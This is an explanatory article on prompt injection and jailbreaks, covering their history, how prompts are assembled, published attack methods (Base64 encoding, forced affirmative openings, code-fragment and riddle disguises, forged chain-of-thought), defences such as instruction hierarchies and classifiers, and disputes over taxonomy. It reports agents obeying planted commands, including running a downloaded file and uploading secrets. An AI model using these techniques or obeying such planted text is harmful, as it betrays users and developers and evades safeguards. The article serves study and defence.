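# Prompt injection and jailbreaks: are they a distinct threat, a fundamental limitation and an AI safety risk?

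## What are prompt injection and jailbreaks?

Prompt injection and jailbreaks are two ways of using text to make a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, act against the instructions or limits its makers gave it. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives an answer its makers built it to withhold, such as directions for making a poison. In a prompt injection, the model carries out a command contained in text it should only be reading, such as a web page it is summarising for someone. Both attacks can consist of ordinary sentences, and many take no programming.

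### How a prompt comes together

A language model takes in text and predicts how it continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on everything before it. A chatbot user sees only part of what the model receives, because the software around the model first combines the user's question with text from other sources into a longer text called the prompt.

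*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, represents the whole prompt as a triple, C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. Here s is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text, such as "you are a helpful financial assistant". The user's message is u, and d is everything else the model reads, including retrieved documents, web pages, emails, tool outputs and messages from other AI systems. A model that works as intended takes its instructions from s and u and treats d only as material to work with.

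A developer thinks of the prompt as that triple, but the model gets a single string. OpenAI (2025) has published the format that its freely downloadable gpt-oss models expect. In an example where the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the string opens with a system message giving the model's identity and the date. Next comes a developer message, which is what most people mean by the system prompt. It contains an instruction to be friendly and a description of a tool that looks up the weather. The user's question follows. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a label at the start of each message gives its role. The model continues the string with a little reasoning and a request to use the weather tool. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the string under a tool label, and sends the whole string through the model again for it to continue.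 If the tool had fetched a web page, the page's text would appear in the same place as the weather result.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains how those role labels affect the way a model should treat text. A user label means the text comes from outside, is possibly hostile, and needs a reply. A label for the model's own reasoning means the text can be trusted and acted on. A tool label means the text is outside content to use but never obey. The labels also carry rank. In OpenAI's format, the order from highest to lowest is system, developer, user, assistant, tool, and the higher role prevails when instructions conflict. The model has to learn this ranking in training. It receives data and instructions through the same channel, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) says this design underlies many of the security weaknesses in applications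 built on language models.

### Two kinds of limit

Developers set some of a model's limits in the system prompt. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor. The developer tells the model to help without giving away the answer, and a student asks for just the answer to a quadratic equation. A model that ranks the two instructions correctly starts factoring the equation with the student but doesn't give the solution. Other such rules limit a shop's chatbot to the shop's products or require an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. Developers can write and change these rules quickly, and each rule applies only to the application it was written for.

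Other limits come with the model, whatever application it runs in. Companies first train a model on a vast amount of internet text, from which it learns dangerous knowledge, among other things. They then train it further on example answers that people wrote and on people's judgements of which answers are better. NIST describes this later training as a way to curb harmful outputs, and adds that attackers may try to recover the capabilities it was meant to curb. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests.

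Some companies add a second barrier, called safeguard classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check a model's inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a design in which one classifier checks what the user sends and another checks the model's answer as it is being written. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples it generated from written categories of permitted and harmful content.

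### Who attacks, and who gets hurt

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its developers designed it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who enters the prompt in their own message. Since the user gets what they wanted, any victim is usually someone outside the conversation whom the answer helps the user harm.

A jailbreak may work on one question and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) define it as a strategy that consistently gets past the safeguards on most of the target questions in a given field. To test Anthropic's defences, they give testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and ask for one strategy that draws detailed answers to all of them. Someone trying to build a weapon would have many questions,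 and a universal jailbreak would save them from having to find a new trick for each one.

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows untrusted text as if it were an instruction from someone it should obey. In direct prompt injection, the user types that text into an application and overrides the developer's instructions. The victim is usually the business behind the application, whose support bot might recommend a competitor or reveal its confidential system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, a third party who may never use the application plants the text in a web page, email, file or tool result. A model then reads it while working for a user, who is usually the victim.

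| Attack | Attacker | Where the text enters | Who usually bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The user's message | Outsiders whom the answer helps to harm |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The user's message | The developer or business running the application |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | A web page, email, file or tool result | The user, or an organisation whose data the model can reach |

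Real cases don't always fit the table. An attacker can put a command into text on his own website and count on a visitor to paste it into ChatGPT. The command then arrives in the user's message, even though the user is the target. A single message from a malicious user can also get past both a developer's rules and the model's safety training, which is one reason people disagree about where to draw the line between the two attacks.

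### A CV and a riddle

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the standard illustration of indirect prompt injection, a job application. A recruiter's software instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the firm's requirements, and adds each candidate's CV below that instruction. One candidate adds a line to his CV, perhaps in white type on a white background, telling the model to disregard what it has read so far and approve him for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the software extracts the text without its colours, so the model receives the extra line as plain text, like the rest of the CV. The prompt now contains two instructions. If the model follows the candidate's, he gets his interview at the expense of the recruiter and the other applicants.

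The candidate had no login and didn't break into any system. He only sent in a document, as the firm had invited him to do.

Suppose a user asks outright how to make a dangerous chemical, and either the model refuses or a classifier blocks the question. So he disguises it. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of disguise that got past an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers. One is to break the question into fragments, scatter them through a harmless-looking computer program, and have the model put them together and respond. The input classifier receives only code, because the full question doesn't appear until the model has rebuilt it.

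Another technique is to change the vocabulary. The user poses a riddle in which innocent phrases stand for the chemicals, and the model solves it and answers in the same terms. In some successful attacks, the model referred to chemical ingredients as food flavourings. A classifier that checks only the output detects nothing alarming, but the user, who chose the code, can translate the answer back. Anthropic addressed this with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question.

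The recruiter in the first case had honest intentions, and the attack worked against her. In the second case, the user is the attacker, and he gets the model to act against its makers' wishes. He would need the same disguise even if there were no system prompt.

### From a translation prank to agents

Preamble, an AI security company, found prompt injection before it had a settled name. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company wrote privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, after noticing the problem while using OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to classify text. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits that first report to Preamble's Jon Cefalu.

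The public learned of prompt injection in September 2022, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted an example on Twitter. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He took the name from SQL injection, an attack on websites in which someone types a database command into a form meant for something else, such as a username. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, and Willison hoped for something similar in language models. By April 2023, he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current designs.

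Days later, on 15 September, a recruitment start-up called remoteli.io released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Users used prompt injection to make it recite its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. The AI Incident Database lists the episode as *Incident 352*.

Jailbreaking became a popular pastime after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Users wrote fictional scenes in which the chatbot had no restrictions, or told it to simulate a "developer mode" with the filters off. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* uses one of the best-known examples, "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), in which the model plays a version of itself free of OpenAI's rules.

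In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that plant commands in content a model reads. Until then, people had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Microsoft's Bing chatbot could read whatever page was open in the Edge browser's sidebar, and Greshake and colleagues found that text on the page could steer the chatbot even when human readers couldn't see it. They also described how an email assistant might spread an attack like a computer worm, by reading a message with a planted command and forwarding the command to other people. The attacker needed little technical skill and hardly any knowledge of the model. Greshake and colleagues expected the danger to grow as models acted with more autonomy and less human oversight.

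Models that act through tools, for example by browsing, sending email or running code, are called agents and are now common. In October 2024, as Willison reported, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried an attack on a demonstration version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. He made a web page with a single line asking the visitor to download a file and launch it. Claude downloaded the file, changed its permissions so that it would run, and launched it, which put the machine under the control of an outside server. Anthropic had warned users that such things could happen. David C's rule of thumb for judging the stakes is to picture the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. If the recruiter's model can only score CVs, the worst result is that the wrong person gets an interview. If it can also search her files and send email, a line in a CV might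 be enough to leak the other candidates' details.

### Measuring an attack

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test. It sounds simple, but it depends heavily on which attacks the tester tries. Damianakis and Psounis put the attacker's problem formally. He is looking for the text x that brings the following probability as high as possible:

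Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True]

R is the model's response to a prompt containing x, O is the attacker's objective, and JUDGE is a fixed test of whether R meets O. Success is expressed as a probability because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Nobody can try every x, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>250</sup> texts of fifty tokens. Testers therefore try a sample, and its average success rate can be far below that of the best attack.

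Low success rates can also mislead because an attacker can usually try again. In two public competitions that Damianakis and Psounis examined, only about 2% of the distinct submissions succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Many tests of defences use a static list of attacks that worked on some earlier model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack to beat a particular defence. He tries a wording, looks at how the model responds, keeps the attempt that came closest to working and tries again, either by hand or with a program. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences this way. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised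 the rate above 90% for most of them. A low success rate on a static list is therefore weak evidence that a defence will hold against an adaptive attacker.

### Four disputes

People who agree on all of this still disagree about whether jailbreaks and prompt injection are one threat or two. OpenAI traces both requests for forbidden content and planted commands to the same cause, a model following the wrong instruction. Damianakis and Psounis instead treat the attacks as overlapping categories, neither of which contains the other.

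People also disagree about whether prompt injection is a vulnerability at all. A model that follows instructions in its input is doing what its makers trained it to do, so the fault arguably lies with whoever connected it to an email inbox.

It is unclear whether anyone can make a language model immune to these attacks. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully stop prompt injection the way programmers can stop SQL injection. OpenAI reports that training on conflicts between instructions makes its models more resistant, including to attacks they were not trained on, but this is still some way from immunity.

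The last dispute is over whether the problem belongs to AI safety or computer security. OpenAI calls the ability to put trusted instructions ahead of untrusted ones "a core safety property" for models that act in the world. The opposing view is that this is ordinary computer security, because a human attacker exploits a weakness in software, and the attack can work even if the model has no aims of its own.

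## Why do models follow text they should ignore or refuse?

Two early accounts still shape how researchers discuss these attacks. One, from 2023, attributes jailbreaks to weaknesses in safety training. The other, from 2024, attributes the attacks to models' failure to rank instructions by their source. A third, from 2026, addresses the more basic question of whether models can identify the source of a text at all.

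### Weaknesses in safety training

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals are compatible for most prompts, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called this problem competing objectives in *Jailbroken*. In one of their attacks, the user tells the model to open its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Training discourages models from refusing harmless instructions, and this one looks harmless, so the model writes the phrase. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in the model's training text, so the most likely continuation is the forbidden answer. When the researchers changed the opening to "Hello!", the attack on GPT-4 stopped working.

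Their other explanation was mismatched generalisation, meaning that a model's safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the model learned language from. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had learned to read Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Their safety training had probably never included harmful requests in Base64, so they could decode such a request and answer it. The scattered code fragments and the chemistry riddle that got past Anthropic's classifiers exploit a similar gap between what the model can work out and what its safeguards cover.

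Wei and colleagues based attacks on both ideas and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests and 317 others they had kept aside. The attacks succeeded on all 32 and on more than 96% overall. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, however inaccurate, so the figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how much an attacker would have learned. Wei and colleagues also argued that bigger models wouldn't solve the problem, because competing objectives come from what training rewards, whatever the model's size, and a more capable model understands more disguises that safety training has missed.

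Many attacks from that period no longer work. Across six OpenAI models from 2025, Ye and colleagues report success rates of 0–4% for standard jailbreaks and for undisguised harmful requests. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the explanation for why the earlier attacks worked as the prominent hypothesis, but adds that researchers don't sufficiently understand why safeguards fail against particular jailbreaks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the idea of mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques that models resist individually, on the reasoning that safety training can cover each technique without covering the combination.

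None of this explains the recruiter's CV. Approving a candidate for interview breaks no safety rule, so the model's safety training gave it no reason to refuse.

### Teaching models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) offered an explanation meant to cover both attacks, comparing a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, whoever wrote it. The team's remedy was to train the model to follow a ranking of roles, which then had three levels: system, user and tool.

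A model that ignored all lower-ranking instructions would be useless, so the training examples had to show when to follow them and when not to. For compatible instructions, the team split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different ranks. They then trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. They also trained a second model to write commands that would fool the first when planted in web pages.

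The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version trained similarly but without the hierarchy examples. Defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Robustness to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, even though the team had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data.

That last result is the best early evidence that jailbreaks and injections share a cause, but two details weaken it. According to the paper's appendix, the testers put the jailbreaks in the system message. Text there has the highest rank, so a model that had only learned the ranking would have had no reason to discount it. The trained model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Both details suggest that it had learned, at least in part, to recognise what an attack looks like.

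Hierarchy training has since become routine. OpenAI added a developer level between system and user, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five levels, up from three or four in earlier published methods. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) generates training examples automatically by pairing two text-processing instructions and running a short program for each to produce the two competing answers. Ordinary training data also teaches models to obey privileged text. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that chat logs and agent transcripts mostly show models obeying their system prompts. As a result, a model is more likely to obey outside text when software puts that text under a privileged label.

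OpenAI's own successor to the 2024 work is a set of training tasks by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*. They define the ranking mathematically. Let B<sub>0</sub> be the set of all possible responses, and let C<sub>i</sub> be the responses that the instructions of role i allow, counting down from the highest role. Then:

B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ C<sub>i</sub> if that set contains at least one response, and B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub> otherwise.

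Each role can narrow the set of responses that the roles above it allow, but the model ignores an instruction that would rule out all of them. In the maths tutor example, the developer's rule excludes every response that gives the solution. The student's demand for just the answer would exclude all the others, so the model ignores it. Read literally, this approach to roles also allows the model to follow a planted command that conflicts with nothing above it, such as a request to add a link to a summary. Wallace and colleagues had avoided this by treating every instruction on a web page as one to ignore.

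Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacking model that tries out conflicting messages and revises them based on which ones work, while a small program checks each answer. GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to it, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so they still got through about one time in eight. The trained model did slightly worse in comparisons of ordinary chat quality.

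### What a role probe measures

A model can rank instructions correctly only if it can identify the role each one came from. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might resist a planted command. It might detect that the command is in a tool result and so has no authority, in which case the wording wouldn't matter. Or it might recognise a familiar attack, such as a request to send off a file of passwords, in which case an unfamiliar one could get through. The two look the same from outside, so the researchers built what they call role probes to distinguish them.

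A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, which changes from layer to layer. A role probe is a simple statistical classifier that estimates from a token's hidden state which role the model has assigned to the token. To train the probes, the researchers took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and placed every passage under each of five role labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were the same under every label, the probe could identify the role only from the label's effect on the hidden states. In real conversations, the user's text both carries the user label and sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either one.

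For any token t with hidden state h<sub>t</sub>, the probe gives a probability for each role. The researchers call the probability for the model's own reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), its "CoTness":

CoTness(t) = P(CoT | h<sub>t</sub>)

"Userness" and "Toolness" work the same way.

They first applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes, which included the model's reasoning. Under the correct labels, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, which showed that probes trained on web text also worked on dialogue. When the researchers removed every label, the average was still 83%. When they put the whole conversation under the user label, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness, so the probes were responding to style even though they had been trained only to detect labels. The researchers conclude that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like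 reasoning" in much the same way, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

The result held across four freely downloadable models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the researchers placed real users' messages under a tool label, as happens in an indirect prompt injection, the messages still scored 76–88% for Userness and never more than 20% for Toolness.

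### Forged reasoning

If style determines which role a model assigns to text, an attacker should be able to give his own text the authority of the model's reasoning, the most trusted role. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack they call CoT Forgery. The attacker has a second model write a short passage that imitates the target's reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed, then adds the passage to his message. He needs no access to the target's internals and doesn't revise the attack if it fails.

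The attack was tested on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5, using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test. It succeeded about 60% of the time on average, compared with 0–4% for other methods. The success rate exceeded 80% on o4-mini and the gpt-oss models and ranged from 17% to 52% on the GPT-5 models. In a second experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone rarely worked, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to 56–70% on every model tested.

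The forged arguments worked mostly because of their style, not because they were persuasive. When the researchers replaced them with absurd ones, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, the attacks succeeded 60% of the time, against 63% for the plausible versions. When they kept each argument but reworded it in ordinary prose, success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, changing the sentence structure alone reduced it to 26%.

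The probes gave matching results. In gpt-oss-20b, the forged passages averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the reworded passages. Across 626 attempts, the group with the lowest CoTness succeeded 9% of the time and the group with the highest 90%. For planted commands, the command stayed fixed while the text introducing it varied, sometimes just stating that it came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Both experiments took the probe measurements from the prompt, before the model had produced any tokens.

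Developers could train models to spot forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues expect that to work against this particular attack, but they also expect it to have a drawback. If a model can't tell its own reasoning from an imitation, it has to rely less on both, and its real reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what it will do. Charles Ye, commenting online as charlescye, suspects that heavy training against attacks already has this effect.

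### Is role confusion the cause?

A probe's ability to predict an outcome doesn't prove that what it measures causes that outcome. Probes also require access to hidden states, which OpenAI doesn't release for o4-mini or GPT-5, so the only evidence for those models is success rates. The four models that Ye and colleagues probed were fairly small, with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

Owain Mogford, who attacks AI systems professionally to find their weaknesses, repeated the work on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card and got main results in the same direction. He questioned whether what the probe measures causes attacks to succeed or only correlates with their success. When he pushed the hidden states towards or away from "reasoning" without changing the prompt, the success rate barely changed. This doesn't clearly refute a causal role, because pushing along a direction chosen specifically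 to change whether the model complied also had little effect. Swapping in the hidden states of reworded passages cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size also cut it.

Mogford calls the question unresolved, but two observations made him lean towards the thermometer explanation. The probe did not capture about 95% of the internal difference between the forged passages and their reworded versions, and it no longer predicted success among passages in the same style. He tested one model on 16 harmful questions, using forged reasoning and not planted commands.

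charlescye replied that the directions found by the probes are indeed only measurements taken downstream of the real feature. His case for a cause rests on the planted commands. Since the command stayed the same and only the introduction varied, any hidden third factor would have to follow the true role labels, respond to fake declarations of role and affect obedience. Anything that did all three, he argued, would be role identity or a part of it. He conceded that the argument is weaker for forged reasoning, because rewording a passage changes many things at once. Even for planted commands there is a rival explanation, that an introduction naming the user as the source gives the model a reason to obey in plain words. Against that, Userness still predicted success among introductions that all named the user.

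An independent comparison, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), supports the link but suggests that it is only part of the explanation. It tested five ways of detecting injections from a model's internal state, on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each was scored by how well it separated attacks from harmless prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An adapted role probe, which measured resemblance to a system prompt, did better on attacks that succeeded (0.82 and 0.80 on the two models, respectively) than on attacks that failed (0.63 and 0.76). A method that measures how far the model's attention shifts from the user's task to the outside text did better still on successful attacks, scoring 0.95 and 0.89.

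Another of the five methods was best at picking out the attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey infer that recognising an injection and being influenced by one are separate events inside a model. They cite Dong and colleagues' study of Qwen3-8B, which examined 634 steps at which an agent met an injection and a probe flagged it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took an action that did nothing to guard against it. Those cases are hard to explain by perception alone, since a model that has identified a command as suspect has presumably not mistaken it for the user's.

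### Pasted text without an attacker

Models also mix up sources when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models 300 tasks in which a user pastes in a text for editing and types a casual remark underneath. The remark asks for nothing and doesn't belong in the edited text. They counted how often the models included it anyway. In one case, the user mentioned sleeping badly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro added a sleepless night to the technical question it was revising.

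All 20 models made the mistake, at rates ranging from 7.7% of tasks for Llama-3.1-8B to 66.7% for OLMo-2-32B. The rate was 19% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 32% for GPT-5.6-sol. Larger models were not consistently better. Adding a blank line before the remark did not significantly lower the rate for any model. Putting explicit markers around the pasted text lowered it for 19 of the 20, to 2% for Opus and 12% for GPT-5.6-sol.

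Models had more trouble excluding remarks that suited the pasted text. When the researchers followed a piece of code with a casual sentence, Opus never included the sentence, but when they followed the code with a code comment, Opus included the comment 81% of the time. This fits the idea that models sort text partly by how it sounds. The evidence is indirect, though, because the replacement remarks differed in meaning as well as style, and the model had no label to use in the main test. The markers' success also suggests that models can use an explicit boundary when they have one, even if style sometimes overrides it.

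### One mechanism or several?

Forged reasoning works as a jailbreak when a user types it and as an injection when it sits on a web page. In both cases, the text gains authority by sounding like a trusted role, which is good evidence that some jailbreaks and some injections share a mechanism. A developer can also make a jailbreak resemble an injection by writing a safety policy into the system prompt, so that a harmful request conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. Guo and colleagues did this, and their training cut unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%.

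But many jailbreaks don't impersonate anyone, and Ye and colleagues apply their theory only to those that do. A harmful request that a user sends in Base64 is correctly labeled as the user's. A model that perceived roles perfectly could still answer it, because following users is its job. The safety training failed because it didn't cover that way of asking. The recruiter's model has the opposite problem, because it would be right to approve a candidate if the recruiter told it to, and its only mistake is about who is speaking.

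Role confusion therefore seems to explain many injections, and the jailbreaks that imitate a trusted speaker, but it explains the rest poorly. Injections and jailbreaks both exploit gaps in training. Developers use examples to teach models when to refuse and which instructions take priority, and attackers look for wordings that the examples missed. Mismatched generalisation, taken broadly, describes both kinds of failure, but it is much less useful than a role probe for predicting which attack will succeed.

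Two experiments could show that role confusion explains less than this. One would run role probes on successful jailbreaks that impersonate nobody. If the probes identified the user's text as the user's, role confusion could not be why the model complied. The other would test planted commands on a model whose hidden states had been made to follow the role labels regardless of the text's style. If the model obeyed the commands as often as before, the theory would be wrong about injections too.

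## Are they two threats, one threat, or no separate threat at all?

The disagreement over these names is partly about words, but it also has practical consequences, because a developer who misclassifies an attack may repair the wrong part of a system or buy a product that guards against something else. A practical test of any classification is whether the attacks it separates need different fixes.

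### Willison's criterion

Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a reader's reference note on the distinction, reproduces his definitions. Prompt injection attacks an application built on a language model, and it works because the application joins the developer's trusted prompt and someone's untrusted input in one string. Jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters. Willison bases his criterion on the comparison with SQL injection: "if there's no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection".

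In a May 2023 talk included in his series *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison told developers that the attack targets the applications they build, not the models underneath. His example was a translation app whose user asks it to talk like an 18th-century pirate instead of translating into French. Talking like a pirate breaks no safety rule, and nobody would call the request an attack if the developer had given the model no instructions.

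The developer is therefore responsible for dealing with this flaw, because it is the developer who joins trusted instructions to untrusted input. In August 2025 Willison called this habit "the original sin of AI engineering". Safety training, by contrast, is the job of the company that made the model.

On its own, though, the criterion is too broad. Almost every commercial chatbot joins a system prompt to the user's message, so even a DAN jailbreak typed into ChatGPT meets it. Damianakis and Psounis add a second condition, that the attacker's text must override an instruction from the developer or the user. Their example of a pure jailbreak is the "grandma" exploit, in which a user gets forbidden information by having the model play a grandmother. This overrides nobody's instructions if the model has no system prompt. Making a translation tool write computer code is a pure injection, because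 it breaks only the application's rules.

Sander Schulhoff, who ran HackAPrompt, an early prompt-hacking competition, took longer to accept the distinction. He writes on Learn Prompting that he used to consider jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection, partly because he found no agreed definitions when he wrote up the competition. An online discussion that included Willison, Goodside and Greshake changed his mind. He still thinks either attack can produce the same harmful output.

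### A goal and a method

Van hamme's *Unmasking Prompt Injection Attacks* instead treats jailbreaking as the goal of getting past a model's built-in safety features, and prompt injection as one method of doing so. Another method is to poison the training data so that a keyword switches off the safeguards after the model is released. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* likewise counts changing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as a way to jailbreak it.

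If "jailbreak" names a goal and "prompt injection" names a method, a single attack can be both. The distinction also helps show which attacks a defence can stop. A classifier that checks answers for weapons instructions guards against a goal, so it can catch a dangerous answer whether a clever prompt or poisoned training data produced it. Marking outside text as untrusted guards against only one method, and poisoned training data would bypass it.

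The weakness of Van hamme's account is that it uses "prompt injection" for any malicious instruction in a model's input, including the prompts early users wrote to free chatbots from their restrictions. By Willison's criterion, such a prompt is not an injection if the model has no system prompt, because there is no trusted text for it to be joined to.

### How the standard lists file them

Security teams rarely settle such questions themselves and instead rely on published lists. The two best known both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to Pillar Security, a security vendor. One is the 2025 edition of the top ten risks for applications built on language models, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. The other is ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE.

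ATLAS's entries don't support that, since they give jailbreaking a separate number at the same level as prompt injection. But the two categories overlap. MITRE's *Direct*, the entry on injections that a user types, lists generating harmful content as a possible goal of the attacker. That is also the usual purpose of a jailbreak, so two analysts could file the same attack under different numbers.

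Pillar Security concedes that grouping the two attacks has some logic, because both manipulate a model through crafted input. But it complains that vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" without saying whether they mean jailbreaks, direct injections, indirect injections or a mixture, so buyers can't tell what the product will stop.

OWASP's third edition, published in August 2026, again ranked prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises OWASP's definition as any input, from a legitimate user or an attacker, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. Under that definition, most jailbreaks are prompt injections, and so is an honest question that accidentally causes such a change.

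According to Cyber Security News, OWASP based its ranking about 75% on practitioners' votes and about 25% on incident data. The data covered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. Filing practices might also explain part of the gap. If a planted command makes an assistant leak a customer's records, a database may well list the case under "sensitive information disclosure", which OWASP ranks second. The ranking doesn't show how often that happened, but the count of injections would depend on how the database defines them.

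### Six ways to build an attack

Damianakis and Psounis try to avoid the dispute by classifying only how an attacker constructs the text, not what he wants or how the text reaches the model. In their survey, PIAtlas, they hold the attacker's request fixed and identify six other parts of the text he could change to make the model comply.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Example | A defence aimed at it |
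|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Cancelling earlier instructions | Training the model to rank instructions |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Imitating a role label or a tool result | Marking or separating outside text |
| Obfuscation | How easily a checker can read it | Encoding or translating the request | Decoding text before checking it |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming to be the user's boss | Verifying authority outside the prompt |
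| Scenario framing | The situation | Giving the model a new persona | Limiting personas |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Forbidding the model to refuse | Checking the output |

They checked whether six classes were enough by going through 44 earlier classification schemes, several of which covered only jailbreaks. Of the 1,488 categories in those schemes, 779 matched at least one of the six classes, and the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal. None required a seventh class. Jailbreaks and injections therefore seem to use the same set of tricks, although the same people designed the six classes and did the matching.

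How often each attack uses each trick is less clear, because the survey deliberately excluded collections of jailbreaks. Still, 20 of the 24 attack templates it took from one source, Agent-SafetyBench, were jailbreaks, including versions of DAN. The published percentages imply that 16 of those 20 (80%) used scenario framing and 17 (85%) used output coercion. Among all 4,663 templates taken from benchmarks, the shares were 14% and 8%.

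The contrast is sharper with LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people tried to get planted commands past a defended email assistant. In a sample of 4,000 of its templates, 76% faked the source of the text and 67% used social engineering, but only 4% used scenario framing. Twenty jailbreaks are far too few to settle the question, but the pattern makes sense. A jailbreaker already speaks as the user, so he works on the story or the form of the answer, while someone planting text in an email first has to make it seem to come from someone with authority. Both can use forged reasoning, which exploits role confusion.

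The defences in the table depend on how the attack is built, regardless of who sends it, so people who train models or write filters can reasonably treat jailbreaks and injections as one problem.

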